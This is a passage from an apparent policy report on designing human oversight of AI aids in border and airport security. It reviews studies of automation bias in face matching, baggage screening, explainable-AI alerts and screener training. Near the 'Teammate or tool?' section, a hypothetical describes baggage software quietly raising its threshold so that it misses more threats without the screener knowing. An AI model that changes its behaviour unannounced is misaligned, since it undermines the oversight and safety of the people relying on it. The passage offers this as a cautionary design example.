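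The score also affected how sure people became. The further it was from the cut-off, the more participants changed their confidence ratings. The correlation between the score and the change in confidence was 0.68 for matching pairs and 0.63 for mismatches. In the other group both correlations were near zero, so people gained as much confidence on pairs near the cut-off as on pairs far from it.

Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the score. That seems right for a passport desk, with two reservations. They tested the two conditions in consecutive experiments rather than assigning people at random, though they recruited both groups the same way. And the system made no errors, so the experiments didn't test whether a score helps people catch them. A score should help with errors close to the cut-off, but it won't help with identical twins or the best lookalike from a very large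 database, because those wrong matches can score highly.

A score also needs explaining. In this experiment, the researchers stretched the lower part of the software's scale and compressed the upper part to put the cut-off at 0.5. Two pairs of faces equally far from the cut-off in the software's own units could therefore appear as 0.55 and 0.41, and a score of 0.55 did not mean a 55% chance that the faces belonged to the same person. The researchers expected people to find the new scale easier to understand, but left that for later research to test.

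In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 100,000 travellers are impostors, and 20% of impostors and 1% of genuine travellers score between 0.5 and 0.6. That band contains 20 impostors and 999 genuine travellers, so about 1 in 50 people in it is an impostor, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall. "1 in 50" is more useful to an officer than a score of 0.55, but an agency can calculate that rate only if it knows which past travellers were impostors.

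### Marking the bag or marking the spot

Baggage-screening software can flag a whole image or draw a frame around the suspicious object. In *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018) had 140 participants search X-ray images for prohibited items. Twenty worked without help, and the rest had a warning about the whole image, a mark at the exact location, or a choice between these and no help. Marking the location led to clearly better detection and faster answers than the general warning. Letting people choose brought no benefit.

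That is a strong argument for marking threats that the software has located correctly, but people may miss threats outside the mark. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) measured both effects in a simulated chocolate factory. (This Müller is not the Mueller of the face experiments.) Participants looked for a fractured bar in pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars. Before each picture, they read whether an AI had classified the chocolate as faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could put some boxes on intact bars while the real fault was elsewhere.

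The table shows how often the 30 participants in the second experiment gave a wrong answer. Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant.

| What the AI did | Verdict only | Verdict and box |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a fault, box in the right place | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a fault, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault in an intact mould | 9.5% | 6.7% |
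| Correctly reported no fault | 2.8% | 2.2% |

When a box was misplaced, eye tracking showed that participants spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of the pictures with a misplaced box, compared with 75% of those without a box. That drop of 21 points is nearly as large as the rise in errors, so participants seem to have missed the fault mostly because they never looked at it.

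Boxes still reduced errors overall, from 24.3% to 12.5%, and cut the average response time from 3.4 seconds to 2.2. When the AI correctly reported a fault, a correct box prevented about 31 errors per 100 pictures and a misplaced one added about 25. At those rates, boxes reduce errors as long as fewer than about 55% of them are misplaced (31 divided by the sum of 31 and 25), and about 18% were misplaced in the experiment.

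An airport can't simply adopt that 55%, because it treats all errors as equally serious. A frame that helps a screener find an explosive may also make the screener miss a knife elsewhere in the bag, as happened to Huegli and colleagues' screeners when the software framed something harmless. Those screeners did slightly, but not significantly, worse when the software mixed misplaced frames with ordinary false alarms than when all its wrong frames were misplaced. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that screeners can learn to keep looking if every wrong frame means that a weapon lies elsewhere. A checkpoint's software will produce both kinds of error, so screeners would have to learn to finish the search after every frame they clear.

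The shape of the mark also affects what people find. In older research on tumour images, cited by Müller and colleagues, people were better at finding what lay inside a closed circle than inside a broken outline, but worse at finding what lay outside it. A designer can therefore use a fainter mark so that people miss less outside it, but they will probably miss more inside it.

### What an explanation adds

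The red box is also a simple explanation, because it shows which part of the picture supposedly led to the verdict. Explainable AI refers to methods that try to show how a model reached its output. These methods are usually separate calculations applied to a finished model, so an explanation can be wrong when the verdict is right. In the chocolate factory, the AI correctly reported a fault, but people looked in the red box, saw an intact bar, and overruled it.

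People can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong verdict because its explanation sounds good. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some background in AI to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The system was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. A third of the participants saw only its verdict. Another third could also explore dashboard charts that showed, for example, which measurements had counted most and what would have changed the verdict. The rest could ask a language model, which put the same analyses into words. Participants recorded a decision before and after using the help they were given.

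| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Right verdicts accepted, out of 14 | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Correct first answers kept when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

(The third and fourth rows follow from the first two if every decision was a simple yes or no.)

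Someone who copied the system throughout would have scored 70%, and the chat group scored 71%. Both kinds of explanation helped people accept right verdicts, but neither helped them reject wrong ones, and the chat may have made them slightly worse at it. The last row looks more alarming than the one above it, but the two are compatible if the dashboard also led some people to reject wrong verdicts they had first agreed with. The last row may also rest on very few cases, because each person saw only six wrong verdicts. The researchers tested for differences among the three groups together, so the small gap in accuracy between dashboard and chat could easily be chance.

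Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the chat's fluent answers made the system's advice easier to accept and its uncertainty harder to notice, whereas the dashboard's raw readings prompted people to look at the data themselves. Participants rated the chat as slightly more useful.

An explanation can have this effect even if it describes the model faithfully. The calculation starts from the verdict and finds the measurements that favoured it, so an operator receives reasons whether the verdict is right or wrong. Those reasons help the operator judge the verdict only if they look different when it is wrong. Suppose an explanation looks convincing for 95% of right verdicts and 85% of wrong ones. If the system is right 70% of the time, a convincing explanation should raise an operator's confidence to only 72%. An operator whose confidence rises to 90% is overrelying on the system because of the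 explanation.

These explanations also don't reveal when a system is working outside the conditions it was built for. If software developed on well-lit portraits receives a photograph taken through a wet windscreen, it will still produce a score. A heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the score may still highlight the eyes and nose, but it doesn't show whether the software has dealt with such pictures before.

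HSToday's *Why Explainable AI Is Not Enough for Homeland Security Operations* (2026), a column by the intelligence researcher Mark Bailey, argues that the operator of a warning system may know which factors raised a risk score and still not know what changed, when it changed, or what evidence supports the warning. A gap in the data might mean that nothing happened in an area, or that a sensor there failed. Bailey wants alerts that staff can trace to their sources and reproduce from the same data. The column offers no experiment, but the windscreen example is consistent with its argument. A warning that the photograph is too blurred would help an officer more than a better explanation of how the software read the blur.

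Some explanations do help. SHAP, a common method, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Guo and colleagues adapted it to highlight information that people's own judgements had not already captured. In their online experiment, participants who saw this version alongside the standard one reduced their errors more than those who saw only the standard one or no explanation. To build such a tool, an agency would need to know what its staff conclude without the AI.

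### Answering before the machine does

An agency can find that out only if operators sometimes judge a case before they see the output. Judging first also preserves the independent information that made averaging work in the face-matching experiments described earlier. It may not protect people from automation bias, even though someone who has committed to an answer should find it easier to stand by it.

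The experiments give little support for having people judge before they see the machine's output. Nguyen and colleagues' participants all decided first, and those with the chat kept only 11% of their correct answers when the system was wrong. Hua and colleagues' participants also answered first, and still became much less accurate on pairs where the system made an error. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, earlier verdicts influenced the first answers, so those answers were not fully independent. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the output immediately, so judging first may still help somewhat.

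Asking people to rate each pair of faces a second time probably adds little time. Mueller and colleagues' participants took an average of 22 minutes to rate 162 pairs twice (160 pairs plus two attention checks), or about 8 seconds per pair. Carragher and Hancock's participants, who judged each pair once, took about 6.4 seconds per pair. The second rating therefore seems to take around two seconds, or about 3% of a one-minute passport check, though the comparison is rough because the faces and instructions differed.

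In baggage screening, judging first would mean that the screener searches the whole image before any frame appears. This might prevent some of the missed knives, because a frame can't draw attention away from an area that the screener has already searched. But screeners would lose the time that frames save. If the loss were the same 1.2 seconds per image as in the chocolate factory, a lane with 180 bags an hour would need nearly four more minutes of screening per hour, which would be noticeable at a busy checkpoint.

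To save time, an agency could ask screeners for a first answer on a random sample of all bags, flagged and unflagged. That would be enough to measure how often screeners change their minds and whether the changes are improvements. Asking only on flagged bags would not work, because the request would reveal the alarm. Asking on every case makes most sense where the first answer has consequences, for example if a disagreement with the software sends the traveller to a colleague. If officers can quietly replace their first answer, asking for it may add two seconds without changing their final decision.

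### The effort of saying no

A screen can also influence decisions through how much work each answer requires. The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The Home Office said that IPIC applies "business rules" to case records and recommends which immigration action staff might consider next, according to a decision notice from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. This is supposed to save staff from searching for their next case.

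Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024) reported that officials have to give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection, even though the recommendations can concern deportation.

Privacy International, a campaign group that opposes the tool, based its report on internal Home Office documents that it obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The interpretation of those documents is the group's own. The report mentions an "explanation" but doesn't describe what form it takes. In August 2025 the group filed a 94-page complaint with the regulator, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), which alleges that "design nudges" in IPIC and a second tool, for reviewing GPS tags, encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.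 Lawyers quoted by Privacy International said that officials sometimes accepted IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons, as one would expect if the system doesn't ask for any.

The asymmetry therefore looks real, but its effect on decisions is unknown. None of these documents gives the share of recommendations that officials accept, and nobody has compared the tool with a version that treats both answers alike. Based partly on the number of business rules, Privacy International thinks the two tools have probably affected tens of thousands of people. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban on unlawful uses of the tools.

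IPIC still featured in an October 2026 report by another campaign group, Open Rights Group. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which summarised Guardian coverage, the Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions. That reply doesn't answer the objection, because an official who accepts every recommendation is still formally deciding.

Requiring reasons only for rejections is defensible, because those explanations show an agency where its tool goes wrong, and a manager who had to read a justification for every routine acceptance would soon stop reading them. But suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day, thinks 12 of them are wrong, and needs three minutes to explain each rejection. The official would spend 36 minutes a day on explanations and could avoid that work by accepting everything. If the system instead asked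 for a reason in one case out of five, chosen at random after the official had answered, the official would still write 12 explanations in 36 minutes, but accepting a recommendation would no longer be easier than rejecting it. The agency would lose most of its explanations of rejections, though, and officials would still have to write reasons for decisions where the law requires them.

### One screen, redesigned

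In a hypothetical but plausible example, software at a passport desk compares the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. A green "MATCH" fills the top of the existing screen, and two small photographs sit below it. The officer can confirm the result with one large button, but has to open a menu and type a reason to refuse it.

The new screen first shows the two photographs, large and side by side, and the officer taps "same", "different" or "unsure". It then shows the software's score on a scale with the cut-off marked, beside the share of past travellers with similar scores who turned out to be impostors. A separate line warns the officer if the new photograph is blurred or the passport photograph is old. There is no heat map or written rationale. Either admitting or referring the traveller takes one tap, and after either choice the system asks for a reason at random. If the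 officer's first answer contradicts the software, a colleague compares the photographs without seeing either result.

| Feature | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Score and cut-off instead of a verdict | Mueller and colleagues found less bias and better-placed confidence | That this holds for trained officers and for a system that makes errors |
| Past results for similar scores | None | That officers will understand "1 in 50" better than 0.55 |
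| Officer answers first | Combining separate ratings can improve accuracy | That officers will resist wrong results better |
| Warning about poor photographs | Masked faces made people lean more on the software's answer | That a warning changes this |
| No heat map or written rationale | Costs found with chocolate moulds and drone alerts | That faces are similar enough |
| Equal effort for both answers | None on decisions; the Home Office case only describes a design | That effort sways officers |
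| Colleague who sees neither result | Labels sway people whether they come from a person or a computer | That the gain is worth the delay |

Suppose a traveller with a nine-year-old passport photograph scores 0.55. On the old screen, the officer sees green and confirms. With the new screen, the officer first taps "unsure", then sees that the score is just above the cut-off. The screen also shows a warning about the old photograph and, using the invented figures from earlier, odds of about 1 in 50. Asking for a second document is then an obvious step.

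The new screen would help less when a traveller uses a close relative's passport. Mueller and colleagues recall that Shamima Begum, a London schoolgirl, left Britain in 2015 on an older sister's passport. Sisters can look alike to software as well as to people, so the score might be high and the past results reassuring. The officer would have to notice something wrong before seeing the score and past results, or ask a good question afterwards. Asking for the date of birth would not be enough, because a sister would know it.

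## How should the work be divided between people and machines?

A better screen helps only with cases that reach an officer. An agency also has to decide which cases to send to an officer, whether the person or the machine judges first, and whose judgment prevails when they disagree. Five arrangements cover most of the possibilities, and each lets different errors through.

### Advice on every case

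In the simplest arrangement, software marks anything suspicious in the image of each bag, and the screener still looks at every image, marked or not, before deciding. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* describes such a system at Frankfurt Airport, where software began marking prohibited items in carry-on bags in January 2026 and staff still make the final decision.

US checkpoints have used a narrower version. In April 2024, scanners drew a red box around suspected explosives, but officers had to find guns and knives themselves, according to GovExec's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024). Passenger Terminal Today reports that the TSA has certified software from Smiths Detection that looks for prohibited items. A 2026 paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, lists automatic detection of such items among the TSA's aims for AI.

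The screener sees every bag and so can, in principle, correct both the software's misses and its false alarms. A threat gets through if the software and the screener both overlook it, for example because the screener barely glances at an unmarked image, or if the screener dismisses a correct mark. This arrangement saves little time because the screener still has to look at every bag.

### Clearing the easy cases

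Software can also clear most cases itself and pass only the rest to a person. Passport gates and checked-baggage screening already work roughly like this. For cabin bags, manufacturers call this "alarm-only" viewing, and Smiths Detection advertises that it lets operators "bypass routine image review".

European regulators have begun to allow alarm-only screening. Bielby (2026) reported in April that the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which certifies security equipment, had approved the company's software for this use, after national approvals in the Netherlands and Germany. The July list from ECAC (2026) also includes software from a second developer, SeeTrue.

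Screeners who see only the bags that software flags can catch its false alarms but none of its misses. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) warns that outsiders have found it difficult to verify manufacturers' claims about such software. Developers also lack training images of items that rarely turn up in baggage, such as gun parts. Smugglers can split gun parts between several bags, and 3D-printed parts look different on a scanner. The software is probably most likely to miss these items.

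### One checkpoint, two arrangements

A hypothetical checkpoint shows what an agency gains and loses by moving from advice on every bag to alarm-only viewing. All the figures are invented and are the same for both arrangements:

- Of 100,000 bags, 100 contain a gun or knife. The software flags 90 of these and 10% of the harmless bags.
- A screener spends 20 seconds on a flagged bag, and sends 90% of the threats and 20% of the harmless bags for a search.
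- A screener who looks at an unflagged bag spends 4 seconds on it, and sends 50% of the threats and 2% of the harmless bags for a search.
- Each search takes three minutes and always settles the matter.

| | Advice on every bag | Alarm-only viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Threats missed | 14 | 19 |
| Harmless bags searched | about 3,800 | about 2,000 |
| Time looking at images | 156 hours | 56 hours |
| Time searching bags | 194 hours | 104 hours |
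| Total staff time | 350 hours | 160 hours |

Viewing the unflagged bags as well finds five more threats but takes 190 more hours, or 38 hours per threat. An agency that viewed only flagged bags could instead spend that time searching some of the about 8,000 flagged bags that screeners clear on screen, nine of which contain a threat. In 190 hours, staff could search 3,800 of these bags at random and expect to find four of the nine threats. This would take as long as viewing every bag and miss 15 threats instead of 14.

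The totals don't show a difference that matters against a deliberate attacker. If the software cannot recognise a certain kind of printed pistol, anyone carrying one gets through the alarm-only lane. A screener who gets advice on every bag would stop half of them.

Showing screeners a random 5% of the unflagged bags would take only five hours and would at least put such a person at some risk. But it would be a poor way to measure how often the software misses threats, because at these rates it would turn up one missed threat in every 400,000 bags.

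### A study of 33,819 airport images

*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two such rules using X-ray images of bags from a hub airport. More than 100 inspectors had passed or rejected these bags in their normal work. The researchers, several of them from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, ran detection software on the same images and asked an expert to judge which results were correct.

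Under a rule called "reject-priority", the software's alarms are final and staff look only at the bags it clears. Under "clear-priority", its clearances are final and staff look only at the bags it flags, as in alarm-only viewing.

| | Staff alone | Software alone | Reject-priority | Clear-priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited items caught, as reported | 90.3% | 96.1% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Prohibited items caught, recalculated | 90.3% | 96.1% | at most 100% | 86.3% |
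| Harmless images flagged | 4.9% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 1.9% |
| Images staff look at | 33,819 | none | 20,579 | 13,240 |
| Total time | 199 hours | 1 hour | 122 hours | 79 hours |

The reported 100% is an artefact of the expert's tally, which has no category for items that both the staff and the software missed. A rule that stops a bag whenever either one flags it would therefore always score 100%.

The 96.1% catch rate for clear-priority is wrong, and this error has larger consequences. Staff cleared 840 of the prohibited items that the software flagged. Under clear-priority those bags would have gone through, but the study counts them as caught. Without them, the rule catches 7,448 of 8,627 items, or 86.3%, which is worse than staff working alone.

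Staff who knew that the software had flagged a bag might have looked harder and found some of the 840. The study didn't test this, because nobody worked under either rule and the researchers instead combined decisions that people had made without the software.

The comparison does show that letting either party stop a bag reduces misses but raises false alarms, while requiring both to object does the reverse. Huang and colleagues recommend the first rule, reject-priority, for airports and borders, and the second, clear-priority, for parcels and crowded metro stations. Those choices are reasonable, but an airport that adopted reject-priority with this software would search more than a fifth of its harmless bags. The results also provide little evidence about weapons, since about 82% of the bags that staff rejected contained power banks. The software was worse than staff at recognising rare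 items such as knives.

### A check after the person

The machine can also withhold its answer until the person has decided. In *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 86 people judge whether pairs of faces matched. Software also judged each pair, but participants saw its answer only when it differed from their own, and then they decided again.

Participants ended up 93.2% correct. The software alone was right 92.5% of the time, and people who saw its answers from the start were right about 92.3% of the time. These differences are too small to prefer one arrangement for its accuracy, but the pattern of errors is informative:

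- When the software was wrong, the participant had made the same mistake in 26% of cases. No warning appeared, and the error stood.
- When the software was wrong and the participant right, the participant kept the right answer 84% of the time.
- When the software was right and the participant wrong, the participant refused to switch 41% of the time.

A late check therefore preserved good first answers better than it corrected bad ones. It interrupted people on only about 15% of the pairs, so it need not take much time.

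Security agencies seem to use this arrangement less than the others. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Aarti Singh, a professor of machine learning, on a medical version in which AI flags cancers that a radiologist may have missed. Singh reasons that a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. A checkpoint could similarly have software examine only the bags that screeners have cleared.

### Two people before an arrest

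When a wrong match could get someone detained, an agency can require two people to confirm the match separately, as the EU's AI Act does for some face searches. How much this helps depends on how well each person can spot a false match.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by DHS, measured how often 801 untrained volunteers accepted false matches made by commercial face recognition algorithms. The volunteers judged pairs of different people whom the algorithms had scored as matching, mixed with some genuine matches, without seeing the algorithms' answers. They accepted 21% of the false matches that would pass a strict cut-off, which allows one false match in 100,000 comparisons, but fewer than 10% of those that would pass only a lenient cut-off.

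If two such reviewers made independent errors, both would accept only about 4% of the false matches at the strict cut-off. But the volunteers confirmed only 67% of the genuine matches, so two of them would both confirm only 45%. If reviewers tended to make the same errors, adding a second one would screen out fewer false matches and fewer genuine ones. Losing genuine matches may be acceptable before an arrest, when officers can look for other evidence. It would be much harder to accept if a second confirmation were the only way to stop a wanted person from boarding a plane.

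Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter cut-offs make human review less effective. Reviewers do miss a larger share of the false matches they see, but they see far fewer. At a cut-off of one in 1,000, a million comparisons between different people would produce 1,000 false matches, and the volunteers' results imply that a reviewer would accept about 90. At one in 100,000, there would be ten false matches, and the reviewer would accept two or three. An agency shouldn't loosen its cut-off to raise the share of errors that its reviewers catch.

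The choice of algorithm may matter too. The results imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the hardest false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% from another, although all four were similarly accurate. Each algorithm contributed only three such pairs, so a larger test could give a different ranking.

### Action with a chance to stop it

Some machines act before a person approves the action. For example, network defence software can cut off a computer that seems to be under attack and let an analyst cancel or reverse the step afterwards. This makes sense when waiting for approval would give an intruder time to copy files.

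The analyst can cancel a wrong intervention, but when the software overlooks an attack, there is nothing to cancel. The analyst may also notice a wrong intervention only after it has taken effect. Suppose the software gives 60 seconds' warning and the analyst, busy with other alerts, looks at that screen once every ten minutes. Even an analyst who judged every warning correctly would see only about one in ten before the computer goes offline.

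Whether someone can undo the action therefore matters more than how long the countdown lasts. For example, an analyst can reconnect a computer within minutes, but nobody can undo a traveller's missed flight.

### How designers choose

Designers have traditionally given each task to either people or machines, depending on which does it better. Cohen, Grimm and colleagues (2025), in *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together*, trace this approach to Fitts' list, which compares the strengths of the two. They extend the list to dogs and find that it correctly predicts how security screening works today, with dogs sniffing for suspicious scents, machines scanning, and people inspecting suspicious items by hand.

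Such a list doesn't show what happens when work passes from one party to the next. Cohen and colleagues point out that X-ray operators typically rotate between machines, whereas dog handlers often work only with particular dogs they have learned to read, so an agency that treated all detectors as interchangeable would make staffing mistakes.

Designers use interdependence analysis to work out, for each step, who depends on whom and what each of them has to be able to see, predict and redirect. Edakoth and colleagues distinguish pooled work, in which person and machine judge separately and a rule combines their results, from sequential work, in which one has to finish before the other can start. Alarm-only viewing is sequential, so a technician who changes the software's cut-off also changes the screener's workload and the kind of image the screener sees, perhaps without telling anyone at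 the lane.

For an alarm-only lane, the analysis might begin like this:

| Who | Needs to see | Needs to predict | Needs to redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | The whole image, as well as the marked object | Which harmless objects the software tends to mark | A flagged bag, to a search or onwards |
| Colleague who searches bags | What the software marked, and where | How many bags will arrive in the next few minutes | A bag, back through the scanner |
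| Shift supervisor | The share of bags flagged in each lane | How the queue will grow if that share doubles | The lane, back to full viewing |

Filling in the table can expose a missing control. If the belt immediately releases every unflagged bag, a screener who hears that a passenger is behaving strangely has no way to hold that passenger's bag.

### From design to testing

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of military AI, treats managing interdependence as central to teamwork. Its committee rejected the assumption that a person with an AI system will outperform either alone. It judged that this happens only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. The later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues supports this caution.

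The committee's main lesson on testing is that laboratory accuracy is not enough. It describes a system for detecting eye disease in diabetics that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers discovered the reasons only in the field. The committee therefore wants designers to watch and interview the people who do the work, and to test people and AI together in conditions at or beyond the AI's limits. At a checkpoint, those conditions could include an unfamiliar type of tray, a damaged sensor or a weapon made of a new material. The committee found little research on how to run such tests.

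The CHIMERAS project (Collaborative Human-AI Interdependence Models for Explainable, Resilient, and Accurate Screening) at Arizona State University is studying part of this problem for DHS. CAOE, the DHS-funded centre that supports the project, reports in *CHIMERAS* that it uses two experimental platforms, Facewise for face matching and AIID for baggage inspection. The researchers vary whether the person or the AI decides first and what explanation the AI gives. They also want to find out whether the pair has strengths and weaknesses that neither has alone.

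In earlier studies, some of the AI models were less accurate than TSA officers, which limited how much they could help the officers. The researchers are therefore reworking the models to perform at least as well as people. They are collecting data from online participants and expert users, and plan to continue at airports. The project does not appear to have published results yet. Its airport phase could be particularly valuable, since most of the evidence on who should answer first comes from people who did not have a queue waiting.

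### Teammate or tool?

Nancy Cooke, who leads CHIMERAS, describes its subject as "effective teaming of humans and machines". Researchers disagree about whether teaming is a good way to think about software.

Those in favour argue that teams do better when their members share goals, communicate and adjust to one another. In DomPrep, Kristin Cook of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and colleagues imagine a digital partner for a patrol officer. It learns the officer's habits, watches drone footage, arranges backup without being asked, and gives only a short spoken summary while the officer is driving. The National Academies committee cites studies of military teams in which the most successful crews communicated clearly and took on extra tasks when needed. It also argues that a team member need not be human, since armed forces have long worked with animals.

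Ben Shneiderman thinks that calling machines teammates misleads users. He prefers terms such as "active appliances", which make it plain that the machine serves a person's goals and that the person stays in control. Members of a team share the blame for a failure, so an officer who thinks of a face-matching app as a partner may come to feel that it was partly responsible for a wrongful arrest, even though an app can't testify or lose its job.

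Cook and colleagues would still leave the decision to pursue a suspect to the officer. The National Academies committee says that calling a person and a machine a team does not make them equals.

In 2021, Konaev and colleagues still considered the military's intelligent systems largely tools. Language models have since made it much easier to converse with machines, but a teammate does more than talk fluently.

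The main difficulty is mutual adjustment. Suppose baggage software detected that a screener was falling behind and raised its criterion so that it flagged fewer bags. A considerate colleague might do something similar, but the software would miss more threats without the screener's knowledge. Designers can borrow specific habits from good teams, such as announcing a change before making it. The evidence from human crews doesn't show that officers perform better when they call the software a teammate, and Shneiderman's vocabulary seems safer for a training manual.

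### Stopping, falling back and disagreeing

A person in charge of a system needs a way to stop it. The agency has to decide who may do so. For instance, it might let any screener stop a single bag but only the shift supervisor stop a whole lane. It also has to decide what happens next, because a stop button that lets the remaining bags through unchecked is worse than none. Staff also need to know when to stop the system. They will soon notice a detector that fails by flagging everything, but in an alarm-only lane they may not notice one that flags nothing, because the screener simply has no bags to review. The supervisor's display should therefore raise an alert when the share of flagged bags falls unusually low.

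When the system is off, people have to do its work. At the invented checkpoint, screeners spend 56 hours looking at images if they view only alarms. Without the software, they would have to look at all 100,000 bags, which would take 111 hours even at four seconds each. An agency that had cut its staff to match the software would have about half the people it needed, and they would be out of practice with ordinary bags. It could keep some staff on call, close lanes or accept longer queues, but it should choose before the first failure. The National Academies committee also recommends identifying in advance which later steps would suffer if the AI failed, and recording incidents in which it behaved unexpectedly.

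The last requirement is a rule for disagreements between people and machines. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) provides direct evidence for explosives, from two experiments with screeners at two international airports. Screeners and software together detected explosives better when the software's decision was automatic than when screeners could clear its alarms on screen, but false alarms rose slightly.

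That result supports the earlier rule that staff should search every bag that sets off an explosives alarm. Since the consequence is only a search, a screener's suspicion should also be enough to have a bag opened when the software has cleared it. An arrest is more serious. If the app reports a match but the officer sees a different person, the officer should not detain anyone because of the match, even if a colleague agrees with the app. The officer needs evidence that does not come from the face.

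## How can an agency train operators and tell whether their supervision works?

A rule that lets officers overrule software is useful only if they overrule it in the right cases. An agency can rarely tell from ordinary work whether they do, because threats and impostors are rare and most that get through are never found. But it can create test cases with known answers, as airports already do to test how well screeners find weapons. The same method could test how well screeners catch the software's mistakes.

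### Fake threats in real bags

Threat image projection (TIP), which Buser and colleagues used to measure detection, puts stored X-ray pictures of weapons and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. The screener has to respond as usual, and the machine then reveals that the threat was fictional and records the result.

If one bag in 100,000 contains a real weapon and the system adds a fake one to every hundredth bag, the screener sees apparent threats about a thousand times as often as before. The screener also gets regular feedback, and the agency gets a hit rate for each person. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate and let them return to work only after they pass a test. The TSA has a similar rule with a secret monthly target. It also uses the results to adjust its picture library, for example by replacing a picture that nearly every screener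 spots.

Fake threats may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls. Only one in ten screens contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all contained a T, and afterwards showed the students where it was. The students then found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, without more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the extra screens helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

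The benefit didn't spread to other targets. When students had to look for either a T or an O, and all the extra screens contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that they inspected about as many items as before but looked first at those resembling the letter they had seen most often on the extra screens, which may explain the result. An earlier experiment with guns and knives did find a benefit even though the planted weapons were not the exact ones people later had to find, so the match doesn't have to be perfect. But a library of metal pistols may still do little to help screeners find a 3D-printed one.

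Some of the pictures also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained an artefact, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these faults. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray but only 8% for bags and suitcases.

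Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so TIP scores are likely to overstate how well screeners detect real threats. The average hit rate at this airport was 88%. If screeners had caught 98% of the unrealistic images (an invented figure), they would have caught only about 83% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the scores suitable for comparing screeners, because people who do well on TIP also do well on a certification test.

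TIP also has to be switched on. In 2016, GAO's *Aviation Security* reported that TSA had turned it off for an extended period on some new X-ray machines because of incompatible software. Nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP results in fiscal 2013. TSA agreed to GAO's recommendation to collect complete data.

At that time, TSA also ran about 6,500 covert tests a year in which role players carried prohibited items through checkpoints. These tests cover everything from the X-ray image to the bag search, but they average less than one per person per year across a workforce of tens of thousands.

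### What selection and training achieve

The best evidence that training has a lasting effect comes from X-ray image screening. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a four-year study of 5,717 screeners in which detection improved quickly over roughly the first 50 hours of computer-based training and more slowly after that. EU rules require at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. A screener who did only the minimum would need about four years to reach 50 hours, though training before certification shortens that time.

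Those screeners kept training throughout, so the study doesn't show how long the skill would last without practice. The TSA assumes that it fades, and requires officers who have not screened for 15 days in a row to take a return-to-duty course before they work independently again.

In the face-matching results described earlier, trained forensic examiners and super-recognisers both outperformed students. It is hard to say how much of the examiners' advantage comes from training, because people who are bad at comparing faces are less likely to become examiners or stay in the job. Super-recognisers have exceptional natural ability, which an agency can identify with a test.

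Neither result proves that these people would be good at supervising software. In the earlier study of human–algorithm teams, the novices who did best with an aid tended to be good at matching faces without one, which is a reason to select for skill at the task itself. Some people may also have a separate, stable talent for noticing when an aid is wrong. To find out, an agency could test the same officers twice, several weeks apart and with different cases, and see whether the same people did well both times.

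Training can also expose operators to the machine's failures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases so that overseers are competent to reject an output. This is sensible, since an operator who has seen only correct outputs doesn't know what a wrong one looks like. But the students who learned about one letter and not the other give some reason to doubt that practice with one kind of failure prepares people for another. An agency would have to include missed threats, misplaced frames and convincing lookalikes, and repeat the training after software updates.

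It is also unclear how long the effect of such experience lasts. Becker and colleagues measured the benefit of their extra screens while those screens were still appearing, so their results can't show whether it would remain a month after the last one.

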